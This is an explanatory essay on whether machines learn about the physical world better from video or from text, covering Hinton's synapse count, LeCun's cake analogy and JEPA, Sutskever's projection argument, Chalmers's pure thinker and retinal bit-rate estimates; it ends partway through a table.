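The Winograd Schema Challenge asks a program to resolve ambiguous sentences. Its designers thought that only a system capable of full-bodied thinking would succeed, but language models had soundly beaten it by 2021. In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) concluded that the challenge had measured only linguistic competence, and that no linguistic test is likely to reveal much about common sense.

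On this view, a model's failures in text can still be evidence that it lacks common sense, since a test may be too easy to prove common sense but hard enough to reveal its absence. Browning uses language models' mistakes about everyday physics this way in a 2026 episode of The AITEC Podcast. But if no success in text can count in a model's favour, the evidence for common sense has to come from physical tasks such as clearing a table. A text-only model would fail at those however much it had learned about tables, because it can't see or move objects.

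## The view that learning from video should come first

If text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, a machine has to get that knowledge somewhere else. Supporters of the video-first view argue that machines should learn most of what they know by watching the world, as babies do. The idea began as an argument about brains, before language models existed.

### Hinton's count

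Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, compares the number of connections in a brain with the length of a life. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2014, he put the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at about $10^{14}$ and a lifetime at about $10^9$ seconds, which is 32 years. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, quotes the passage and adds that Hinton had been saying this since the late 1970s. The calculation is

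$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}}{10^{9}\ \text{seconds}} = 10^{5}\ \text{synapses per second}$$

If experience has to set the strength of every synapse, and each synapse needs about one piece of evidence, the brain must take in 100,000 pieces of evidence every second. Hinton concluded that people must do a lot of learning without labels, because perception is "the only place we can get $10^5$ dimensions of constraint per second". A parent who named one object a second for 32 years, choosing from a list of 1,000 names, would supply only 10 bits per second, one ten-thousandth of the required rate.

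Hinton (2005), in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, made a similar estimate for vision alone, using $10^{13}$ synapses and a few hundred million seconds of seeing. At 300 million seconds, that is about 33,000 synapses per second, and he estimated that vision supplies millions of bits per second. He argued against attributing much of this knowledge to evolution, because natural selection acts on only one number per organism, its fitness. He thought evolution had probably supplied mainly a good learning algorithm.

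The count depends on the assumption that every synapse needs its own piece of evidence. In *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton used the same two numbers to make a different point. He argued that synapses are much easier for a brain to get than training examples, so it can make sense for a brain to have far more synapses than data, and to use random noise in its signals to keep the synapses from fitting the data too closely. Such a brain could learn from far fewer than 100,000 pieces of evidence per second.

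For a language model, the count gives no reason to prefer video. Qwen3 8B has about 8 billion parameters, the counterpart of synapses, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. Even a network with $10^{14}$ parameters would get about one bit per parameter from that text, at Llama's rate of 3.7 bits per token on Reddit stories.

Hinton no longer seems to think a machine must have senses. In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots know far more than any person, with only about a hundredth as many connections. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says that machines could in principle think without sensorimotor experience, but that sensory input makes an intelligent system much easier to build in practice.

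### LeCun's cake

LeCun turned the argument about brains into a recipe for AI. In a keynote at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake is unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. The icing is supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers, and the cherry on top is reinforcement learning, in which the machine learns from rewards. His slides from the following January give the amount of information involved in each:

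| Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Bits per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry: reinforcement learning | A reward that arrives once in a while | A few, for some samples |
| Icing: supervised learning | A category or a few numbers supplied by people | 10 to 10,000 |
| Cake: unsupervised learning | Any part of the input from any other part, such as future video frames | Millions |

The figures count how much the machine has to predict in one training example. A chess program that learns only whether it won gets about one bit per game. Sorting a photograph into one of 1,000 categories takes 10 bits. A single colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 1.6 million bits. LeCun reasoned that the number of examples a large network needs depends on how much it has to predict from each one, and that a machine with more to predict can be larger.

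However, the millions are raw bits. Most of a video frame is the same as the frame before, so the video's entropy is much lower than its raw bit count, and part of that entropy comes from camera noise and rustling leaves. LeCun acknowledged the problem in 2017 by adding the warning "But these are unreliable bits!" beside the figure.

Next-token prediction scores low by this measure. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 raw bits, which is in the range of supervised learning, the icing in LeCun's cake analogy. Counting a whole page as the sample gives a much larger number, but only because the sample is larger. Yet the recipe has worked best on text. Developers of language models follow it closely, starting with a great deal of text prediction and then adding smaller amounts of training on example answers and rewards. In LeCun and Manyika's interview, LeCun said he had not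 expected self-supervised learning to succeed mainly in language.

In February 2019, LeCun changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" in his cake analogy (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019) and acknowledged that the method did not yet work very well for video. By October, he was calling the self-supervised part a *génoise*, a sponge cake (LeCun, 2019).

Reinforcement learning researchers objected to LeCun's comparison of their field to the cherry on a cake. Researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, which Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed in a 2017 talk. Abbeel's example was Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats whatever the machine achieved as if it had been the goal. A robot that tries to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another normally gets no reward, but with this technique it learns how to push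 the block to the second spot. LeCun's "few bits" therefore describes learning from rare rewards, and researchers can make rewards more frequent.

### What a machine could learn by watching

LeCun chose video because he believed "if we can do video, we can do everything". His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) explains how prediction might lead to knowledge of physics. Suppose a machine has to predict how a scene will look from a slightly different viewpoint. Nearby things shift more than distant ones, so the simplest way to get the prediction right is to represent how far away everything is. A machine that represents depth can find the edges where one thing hides another, and can identify objects as regions that move together. It can then learn that objects still exist when they are out of sight, and from longer predictions it might learn about gravity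 and momentum.

LeCun presents this as a hypothesis and compares it to the order in which infants learn about objects and forces. In his account, language and social knowledge come later and build on what infants have learned about cause and effect. He also favors starting with observation because mistakes in the real world are expensive and dangerous. He argues that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours because someone who already understands physics doesn't need to skid off a road to know that taking a bend too fast is dangerous.

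The arguments for this view give good reason to think that video contains enough information to learn depth and objects, but less reason to think that learning from video must come first. Babies can't read, so the order in which they learn doesn't show that a machine would have to learn in that order.

### Why predicting video is harder than predicting text

A language model might give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each after "At the fork, the car turned". The penalty is one bit whichever word comes next, and when the model generates text, it picks one of the two.

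LeCun's 2022 paper uses a car at a fork as an example of an uncertain future, and the same example shows what goes wrong with video. Suppose the car is white, the road is black, and the car is equally likely to go either way. A pixel on the left branch will have a brightness of 1 if the car goes left and 0 if it goes right. If a model predicts a brightness of $m$ and its penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is

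$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

Predicting 0 or 1 gives an expected penalty of 0.5. The minimum is 0.25, at $m = 0.5$, and the same is true of the pixels on the right branch. The best prediction is therefore a grey, half-transparent car on both branches at once, which will never happen. With hundreds of possible positions instead of two, the faint cars merge into a blur. This is why LeCun wrote in his 2017 slides that simple video prediction gives "the average of all plausible futures" and blurry results.

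The model needs probabilities for whole frames, because separate probabilities for each pixel don't show which pixels go together. The model could correctly give each pixel on the left branch a 50 percent chance of being white, but choosing every pixel separately at those odds would produce half a speckled car on each branch. There are about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible frames of 256 by 256 pixels. LeCun told Manyika that there is no tractable way to represent a useful distribution over them, whereas the number of possible words is finite.

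The number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation, because text has the same problem. There are around $10^{481}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. A video model can also predict a frame piece by piece. LeCun's stronger point is that many details in a video aren't worth predicting. Most words in a sentence affect its meaning, but the exact position of each leaf on a tree hardly ever matters and can't be determined from the earlier frames.

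LeCun's first remedy still predicted pixels but changed the penalty. In 2017 he called generative adversarial networks "the key to predicting under uncertainty". One network generates a future frame with the help of a random input, and a second learns to tell generated frames from real ones. The second network can easily spot a grey car on both branches as a fake, so the first learns to show the car on only one. The results were sharper, but LeCun wrote that they were "far from a complete solution", and he later gave up predicting pixels altogether.

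### How JEPA works

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a description of the missing part of an input instead of its pixels. The description is a list of numbers that the network learns to compute. In the 2022 paper, LeCun says it should contain as much information as possible about the input and be easy to predict from the description of the part the network can see. These requirements conflict, since the position of every leaf on a tree is information about the input but isn't predictable.

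Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). One step of its training goes as follows.

1. The program cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. The context encoder, a neural network, turns each remaining block into a list of numbers.
3. The target encoder, a slowly changing copy of the context encoder, does the same for the complete clip.
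4. The predictor, a smaller network, receives the context encoder's output and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the target encoder's numbers for them.
5. The program measures the error of the predictions and adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the complete clip and $\Delta_y$ marks the missing positions, the training program minimises

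$$\left\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \right\|_1$$

$E_\theta$ is the context encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$ the target encoder and $P_\phi$ the predictor. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop-gradient") means that the program treats the target as fixed and doesn't adjust the target encoder to reduce that sum.

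This kind of training can fail if both encoders output zeros for every video, because the predictor can then also output zeros and have no error, even though the network has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. A language model can't fail in this way because it is trained to predict the next token in existing text, which it can't change.

The 2022 paper discusses two kinds of protection. Contrastive methods also train the network on mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video and the end of another, which it learns to rate as incompatible. LeCun thinks these methods scale badly, because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. He prefers methods that penalize uninformative descriptions, such as those whose numbers barely vary from one input to the next.

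V-JEPA 2 relies instead on the stop-gradient and the slow copy. After each training step, the target encoder's weights move slightly towards the context encoder's, so they are a running average of the context encoder's recent weights. Encoders that output zeros for every input would still get a perfect score. The method works because training rarely reaches that solution, although nothing rules it out.

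JEPA can ignore the leaves, but the car at the fork is harder because its direction is both unpredictable and important, at least to a pedestrian. Suppose the description contains a number that is 0 for left and 1 for right. V-JEPA 2's predictor gives a single answer and is penalized by the absolute difference between that answer and the correct one. With even odds, every answer from 0 to 1 has the same expected penalty of 0.5. If left has a probability of 60 percent, the best answer is 0, which leaves out the 40 percent chance that the car goes right. Predicting descriptions instead of pixels therefore removes unimportant uncertainty, but the predictor still can't represent important uncertainty like the car's direction.

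LeCun's solution in 2022 was a latent variable, an extra input to the predictor that stands for whatever the past doesn't determine. One value would give a description of a car on the left branch, and another a car on the right. Researchers are still working on this. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (November 2026) adds random latent variables to JEPA. The subtitle of another 2026 proposal, Var-JEPA, mentions "bridging predictive and generative" learning, so JEPA may be less distinct from its rivals than LeCun's lectures suggest.

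### Adding actions

A model trained only on video can fill in a missing part but can't predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm. JEPA needs the action as an additional input to do this. In his slides, LeCun (2025) writes the predictor as $\mathrm{Pred}(s_x, a)$, where $s_x$ describes the present and $a$ is the action.

To build such a predictor, Assran and colleagues stopped training V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next. The predictor learns to predict the description of the next frame from the actions and the descriptions of the frames so far. The training used no information about which task the robot was attempting or whether it succeeded. V-JEPA 2 had more than 16,000 hours of video without known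 actions for each hour with them, which fits the cake analogy.

The robot can then plan. A person gives it a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns the photograph into a description $z_g$. For a possible sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the predictor computes the description it expects at the end, and the planning program measures how far that is from the goal:

$$\left\| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

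Here $s_k$ is the current state of the gripper and $z_k$ describes what the camera sees now. The program tries many random action sequences, keeps the best, tries new ones similar to those, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then checks the camera again and makes a new plan. This is action-conditioned prediction in the full sense. In Assran and colleagues' experiments, it let a robot arm pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen before.

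The robot did not work out the stages of a longer task by itself. To have it pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, the experimenters also gave it photographs of the object in the gripper and of the object near its destination. LeCun plans to replace such help with a hierarchical JEPA, which Dawid and LeCun (2023) call the building block of his proposal in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. Its lower levels would predict the next moments in some detail, and its higher levels would drop more detail to predict further ahead. A high level might plan to get to the airport, and lower levels would break that plan into smaller steps, down to individual muscle movements. The world model is only one part of the design, which also has modules for perception, memory, choosing actions, evaluating outcomes and configuring the other modules for the task.

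### Generating video instead

Other researchers also want machines to learn from video, but train them to generate it. Many of their systems are diffusion models. During training, the program adds noise to real video, and the network learns to remove a little of it. To generate a video, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step. Because different noise leads to different videos, a diffusion model can show the car on the left branch one time and on the right branch the next. Nvidia's Cosmos, one such system, learned from 20 million hours of video, about 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2.

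The blurred average is therefore no longer a good objection to generating video, and LeCun now makes a different one. He told Manyika that many people's instinct in recent years had been to "just tokenize the world" by cutting frames into little squares and predicting them as if they were words, and that this doesn't work very well. Assran and colleagues say that generative training emphasises unpredictable details, such as the location of each blade of grass in a field, and that researchers often judge the results by how good they look instead of by whether a robot can plan with them. They suspect that one reason is the computation required, since a planner that compares hundreds of possible actions would have to generate a video for each.

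The objection about computing time is convincing as long as generating video is slow, but faster computers would weaken it. The objection about detail is harder to assess, because modern generators don't work directly on pixels either. The version of Cosmos that Assran and colleagues tested first compresses the video into a shorter code and predicts the code. Unlike JEPA, the generator must be able to turn its code back into a convincing picture, so the code has to keep details such as the grass. JEPA's description can omit them, which saves computation, but if the encoder drops a hairline crack in a cup, there is no reconstructed picture to show that it is missing.

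LeCun makes two claims, one about data and one about method. He thinks machines should learn mainly from video, and that they should do so by predicting descriptions. People can accept either claim without the other. The makers of Cosmos agree with him about video, but their models generate video rather than predict descriptions. LeCun has also worked with Hai Huang and Randall Balestriero on LLM-JEPA, which applies his method to language models. Showing that JEPA is the better method would therefore not show that text contains too little to learn from.

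LeCun founded AMI Labs to build world models of this kind, after years as chief AI scientist at Meta's research laboratory. The initials stand for "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the intelligence of people and animals, which includes understanding the physical world and planning. He told Manyika that he was devoting all his efforts to systems that find an abstract representation of what they observe and make predictions in it. He doesn't think larger versions of existing systems will be enough, and expects to need "a few conceptual breakthroughs" first.

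## The view that text is a rich record of the world

Many people who build or study language models think text is a rich source of knowledge about the world, though LeCun thinks it is a poor one and wants machines to learn from video partly for that reason. Writers see the world and act in it, so what they write depends on what the world is like. They also leave out most of what they see and keep what matters to people, which may make text easier to learn from than raw video.

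### Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever described text as a projection of the world in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Alan Thompson published a transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). A projection, somewhat like a shadow, loses a great deal, but its shape depends on the object. After "The kettle boiled, so she poured the", the next word is more likely to be "water" than "gravel" because people use kettles to boil water. A model that represents whatever made the writer choose a word should therefore predict the word better.

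Sutskever had believed this since OpenAI's early days, when he thought of prediction as a form of compression. He argued that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". His early evidence was a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had labelled the reviews. A reviewer's opinion affects the wording of the whole review, so tracking it makes the next character easier to predict.

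His best-known example is a detective novel. On the last page the detective announces the murderer's name, and the model has to predict it. If there are four suspects, a model that uses only their names gives each a probability of 1/4 and receives a penalty of 2 bits. If a model uses the clues well enough to give the murderer a probability of 97 percent, the penalty is 0.04 bits.

The example is persuasive, but solving the murder barely improves prediction of the book as a whole. A novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens. At 3.7 bits per token, Llama's rate on Reddit stories, predicting the whole book takes about 490,000 bits, and solving the murder reduces that by two. Training strongly favors following the plot only if doing so also helps predict many other words, such as those describing who avoids whom at dinner. A model could also do quite well at naming the murderer without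 following the plot, by picking the nicest suspect, because mystery writers like a murderer who seemed harmless. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes Sutskever as saying that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and the habits of mystery writers are part of that process.

Shortcuts run out sooner in a physics exercise. Suppose a stone falls from 45 metres, and the exercise says to take $g$ as 10 m/s² and ignore air resistance. The solution ends with the time it takes to land:

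$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 45}{10}} = 3\ \text{seconds}$$

A model could memorise the answers for a few common heights, but only something equivalent to the formula will work for every height and every planet. This is good evidence that text can reward a model for learning physics. But the exercise covers only textbook physics, and because it leaves out air resistance, it teaches nothing about how a crumpled sheet of paper falls.

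Predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. The forum post *Quick thoughts on language models* points out that a writer can make things up, while the model has to work out what the writer was thinking. A perfect predictor would therefore be far more capable than a person, though the post adds that larger models may never come close to perfect prediction. Sutskever was more optimistic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He also thought that a model could surpass the people it learned from by extrapolating to what someone with much greater insight would do.

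Sutskever thinks vision has some use. He told Huang that people hear only about a billion words in a lifetime, so they have to learn from their eyes as well. A model that reads 30 trillion tokens gets more than 22 trillion words. If some fact about how things look comes up once in a billion words, a person will hear it about once, and the model will read it more than 20,000 times. Sutskever's example was that a text-only model, which has never seen a photon, can tell you that red is more like orange than like blue, because visual information "slowly leaks in through text".

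He therefore preferred to talk about an "exchange rate" between text and vision rather than about things that text can't teach, although he granted that images would add some things that text doesn't capture. He also said yes when Huang asked whether a machine could learn the physics of the world by watching videos, so his disagreement with LeCun is much more about text than about video. If there is an exchange rate, a machine can learn almost anything from text, given enough of it. LeCun thinks that much of what babies learn can't be learned from any amount of text.

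### Could a predictor get by with surface rules?

Sutskever's argument assumes that a model can't predict text very well without modelling the world. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) finds this plausible for an algorithm that truly minimised prediction error, but he lists three ways the argument could fail: neural networks might be unable to think at all, an algorithm that doesn't think might predict text just as well, or the best algorithm might exist but be impossible to find through training.

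Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that predicting the next token doesn't require a world model. People reject the grammatical sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A machine that knew nothing about either could also reject it, if it treated "the fridge" and "the apple" as different parts of speech and had a special rule about which of them can come before "is in". With enough text, a machine could learn a huge number of such rules. Spiegel conjectures that language models have done something like this, with rules too abstract for people to make sense of, and that the result is "a model of syntax". He thinks a network will probably learn something easier than a world model if that is enough to predict the next token.

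This is the best objection to the projection argument, but the fridge example partly weakens it. With 10,000 nouns for objects, there are about 100 million ordered pairs, and each would need its own rule. A network that stored each object's size would need only 10,000 numbers, and it could also handle pairs that nobody has written about. So if networks learn whatever is easiest, they should often learn sizes. Spiegel could call this just a more abstract rule about words, but the rule would match a fact about the objects, which is close to what situation tracking requires.

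The objection is stronger for knowledge that seldom affects what people write. Suppose some piece of physical insight would reduce a model's prediction loss by 10 bits, but only once in a million tokens. The average reduction is 0.00001 bits per token, and a network with limited capacity would reduce its loss more by learning other things. Sutskever claimed that the more accurately a model predicts text, the more detailed its picture of the world becomes. That is consistent with a model that is excellent on common subjects and relies on crude shortcuts for rare ones.

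Spiegel also warns against generalising from board games. Researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in Othello and found that they could work out the state of the board from its internal activity. But the moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, and there is no reason to believe that descriptions determine the physical world in the same way. Spiegel adds that Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be done with pen and paper. Even in Othello, the network picked up some rules that don't hold in every game.

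Learning only surface rules is as much a problem for models trained on video as for those trained on text. The blogger Peike Li writes that getting the output right does "not automatically" force a system to model the world correctly, whether the output is words, frames or pixels. For example, a network can learn what falling usually looks like without learning why things fall.

A cruder version of the objection is that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks this confuses two levels of description, and that people predict sense data at the same level at which a model predicts tokens. Chalmers makes a similar point about evolution, which selected animals only for fitness and still produced new kinds of mental process. These replies show that a simple training objective can have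 complicated results, but they don't address Spiegel's claim about what the results were.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued the "no" side of the 2023 debate on sensory grounding. Chalmers had set out his case that January in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division. There he argued against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. If the thesis is true of every possible thinker, and reading text doesn't count as sensing, then a text-only model can't think, however well it predicts.

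Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. But the floating man has senses and just isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

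1. People can conceive of such a system without any obvious contradiction.
2. If people can conceive of something in this way, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. The reasons that philosophers and psychologists have offered fall short, because they show at most that some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the environment.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

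Most of the dispute is about the third step. The concept of red may well consist partly of sensory experience, but this is much less plausible for the concept of two. Some psychologists hold that even people's mathematical concepts have a sensory basis, and Chalmers replies that even if so, little would follow about machines. He calls his arguments "far from conclusive", since all thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves sensing.

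Chalmers grants that his pure thinker, which has no senses, could think about logic, mathematics and itself, and could have the ideas of cause and law. It could also hypothesize that certain quantities in the outside world obey certain equations. But it could not fully grasp red, loud or painful, or what it is to dance, and its idea of space might be purely mathematical. It couldn't think about Barack Obama as people do, because nothing would connect it to him.

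Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. Language would connect it to the world. It could read that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and think about him in much the same way as people who know him only from newspapers. It could also infer many things it had not been told. Chalmers gives the example of a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown on the N, R or W). The simplest explanation of all these answers is a particular network of stations and lines, so we can expect a good model to infer the network. The model would not know what a platform looks like unless other text described one.

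As Chalmers says, none of this shows that any actual language model thinks. It also doesn't contradict LeCun on the main question, because a machine could think and still know very little about glasses and tables. In his debate slides, Chalmers added that models don't need grounding for "good enough performance on cognitive tasks". When asked whether current models understand, he answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

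The question closest to LeCun's is whether senses make a machine better at tasks that don't involve them. Chalmers had results from GPT-4, which came in a text-only version and one that also handled images. On standardised tests such as law school exams, the two versions scored the same or nearly the same. Vision helped more when questions included diagrams. Sutskever recalled that it raised GPT-4's score on a high school mathematics competition from perhaps 20 percent to 40 percent, but the text-only version couldn't see the diagrams in those questions.

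Experiments by Pavlick and her colleagues support the view that text carries enough information. According to Chalmers, they found that text-only models represent colours and spatial directions in nearly the same arrangement as models that also learn from images. He expects two powerful models to do equally well on tasks in words if they get the same information, even if one gets its pictures as text. LeCun could agree, since his objection is that the models don't get the same information. A photograph written out as a list of pixel values is technically text, but people don't put such lists on web pages.

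### The work people do before they write

The projection argument explains how knowledge of the world could get into text. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue that text might be an unusually good place to find that knowledge, because a language is "a treasure trove of culturally evolved abstractions". The word "infection", for example, groups together illnesses that look nothing alike, and it took people a very long time to see what they had in common. Someone who learns the word gets the category without having to discover it, along with many sentences about causes and cures. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that any powerful enough learner, human or artificial, acquires a compressed model of the world from language.

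Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, compares text with what a camera records in Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). He imagines a camera pointed out of the window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A system that tries to predict everything in the scene could spend a very long time modelling the ice particles in the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. In text, he says, people have already reduced the scene to "those bits that we as humans care about".

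The sentence "The glass slid off the counter and broke." takes up 41 bytes. A three-second colour clip of the same event, at 256 by 256 pixels and 25 frames per second, takes up 14.7 million raw bytes, about 360,000 times as many. Most of the extra bytes describe details like the grain of the counter and the light on the wall. The person who wrote the sentence noticed that the glass mattered and left those details out.

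The fact that people write down what matters to them doesn't prove that a model learns more from a byte of text than from a byte of video. Telephone numbers matter enough to write down, but a model learns nothing general from them. Comparing text with video therefore requires a measure of how much learnable structure each contains, such as epiplexity.

The selection argument starts from the same fact as LeCun and Browning's thinness argument: writers leave almost everything out. Whether this helps or hurts depends on what the learner needs to know. For a doctor or a lawyer, writers have mostly chosen the right details to mention. But a robot that has to catch a glass falling off a counter needs the glass's speed and the angle at which it left the counter, and a sentence saying that the glass fell contains neither.

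### Levine's position between the camps

If text is useful because people have already done much of the work of making sense of the world, how much of that work can a language model do for itself? Levine (2025) takes up this question in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who sit facing the wall of a cave and know the world only from shadows. *The Cave Allegory Revisited*, by another writer, puts GPT in a deeper cave, where it can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talking about them.

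Levine asks why predicting the next token has worked so much better than predicting the next video frame, even though video shows the physical world directly. He told Patel that the idea of getting intelligence from video prediction is older than that of getting it from text. One possible explanation is that language models learn the way minds do. Physicists accept Hooke's law of springs because it is simple and predicts well. By the same reasoning, a simple algorithm that reproduces so many of the mind's abilities might be the one the mind uses.

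Levine prefers a less flattering explanation. People developed concepts and ways of reasoning from their experience of the world, and wrote them down. A language model copies some of these from the writing without having to work out how people developed them. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video model can't do the same, because footage of a street doesn't contain anyone's thoughts about it. It has to develop concepts and ways of reasoning from the footage itself, and nobody yet knows how to make it do that well.

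Levine agrees with Sutskever that text contains much of what people know, and with LeCun that a machine would not learn from experience by predicting text. Those who answer "no" can accept most of this, because a model that copies an ability from people still has that ability. Quanta Magazine (2025) introduces an interview with Pavlick by cautioning that AI can sound like a human without learning the way humans do.

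"Copying" can make the models sound more limited than they are. Levine himself told Patel about a student's favourite example, in which a language model writes a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet. People rarely use that alphabet for anything except showing how single words sound, so the model is very unlikely to have seen such a recipe and must be combining things it learned separately. The Gradient's essay makes a stronger claim than Levine does. Spiegel thinks models acquire the concepts people ended up with but not the general ability to form new ones. That claim is harder to assess now that developers also train models with rewards for correct answers, because a model can get those rewards with a method nobody wrote down.

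Sutskever's later remarks fit Levine's account fairly well. In November 2025 he said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Melanie Mitchell quotes the remark in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, where she argues that models do well on some problems and fail on similar ones because they learned by mimicking human language. But Sutskever wasn't taking back what he had said about text. A learner can make poor use of a rich source, and a machine that generalises badly from text might generalise badly from video too.

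Levine doesn't recommend video alone as the remedy. He told Patel to imagine spending a year watching recordings of every kind of sport, and only then finding out he would have to play tennis. Someone who knew this from the start would have known what to look for. Levine thinks a robot with a job to do has the same advantage, because the job determines which parts of a scene matter.

In the meantime, his company takes its general knowledge from models trained on text and images. Five years earlier, he said, researchers had almost no idea how to give a robot common sense, but a language model can now make a reasonable guess about what will happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. Physical Intelligence built its robot system on Gemma, an open model from Google, and then added a module that controls the motors, which is nearly the reverse of the order LeCun recommends.

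## Does the number of bits measure how much can be learned?

The bandwidth argument assumes, though LeCun doesn't say so, that a learner who receives more raw bytes has more to learn from. Vision is a good test of this assumption because neuroscientists have counted bits at several points between a person's eyes and hands. The number of bytes a child receives in four years, or 57.6 million waking seconds, depends enormously on where one counts, which is a problem if bytes are supposed to measure how much there is to learn.

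### Counting bits from the eye to the hand

Cones are the cells that detect light in daytime. Zheng and Meister estimate that each can transmit about 270 bits per second, which makes 1.6 gigabits per second for the 6 million cones in one eye. The retina then compresses the signal before it enters the optic nerve. Nerve fibres communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses that carry about 2 bits each. Under strong stimulation the fibres average 50 spikes per second, so a nerve with a million of them can carry at most about

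$$10^6 \times 50 \times 2 = 10^8\ \text{bits per second}$$

That is 12.5 bytes per second for each fibre, close to the 10 bytes that LeCun (2024) assumed in the first version of his calculation. His earlier figure was therefore roughly the most the nerve could carry.

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) came closer to measuring ordinary seeing by recording from guinea pig retinas while showing films that imitated natural motion, such as passing objects and the jitter of a resting eye. A cell's response to the same film varies from one showing to the next, so they played each film 60 to 100 times and subtracted this random variation from the total. Different types of cell sent 6 to 13 bits per second on average, and the whole nerve, with about 100,000 fibres, sent 875,000. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send about 8.75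 megabits per second. Two nerves would send 2.2 megabytes per second, almost the same as the 2 megabytes in the current version of LeCun's calculation (2025). More recently, *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reported a median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice, which is within the range found in guinea pigs.

LeCun's current figure is thus a reasonable estimate if we can simply add up the information each cell sends. Koch and colleagues did so for convenience, but noted that the cells' messages partly overlap. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* reconstructed a bar's movements from the activity of salamander retinal cells and found that, after the first cells, extra ones added very little. The overlap may be smaller for natural scenes, which are more complex than a single moving bar. A person's two eyes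 also see mostly the same scene. Counting only one eye lowers the child's total to $6.3\times10^{13}$ bytes, less than LeCun's total for text.

The bit rate drops as signals travel further into the brain. According to *The restless brain*, only about 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes.

Visual data can also be measured by the size of compressed video files. High-definition streaming takes about 5 megabits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in the New York Times, and Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives 8 megabits per second for a high-quality YouTube video. The table also includes a low-quality file at an assumed 1 megabit per second. Text can also be compressed. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens take up $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes raw, but would take up about $1.4\times10^{13}$ bytes at 3.7 bits per token,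 Llama's rate on Reddit stories.

| What one counts | Bits per second | Total in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | $2.3\times10^{16}$ |
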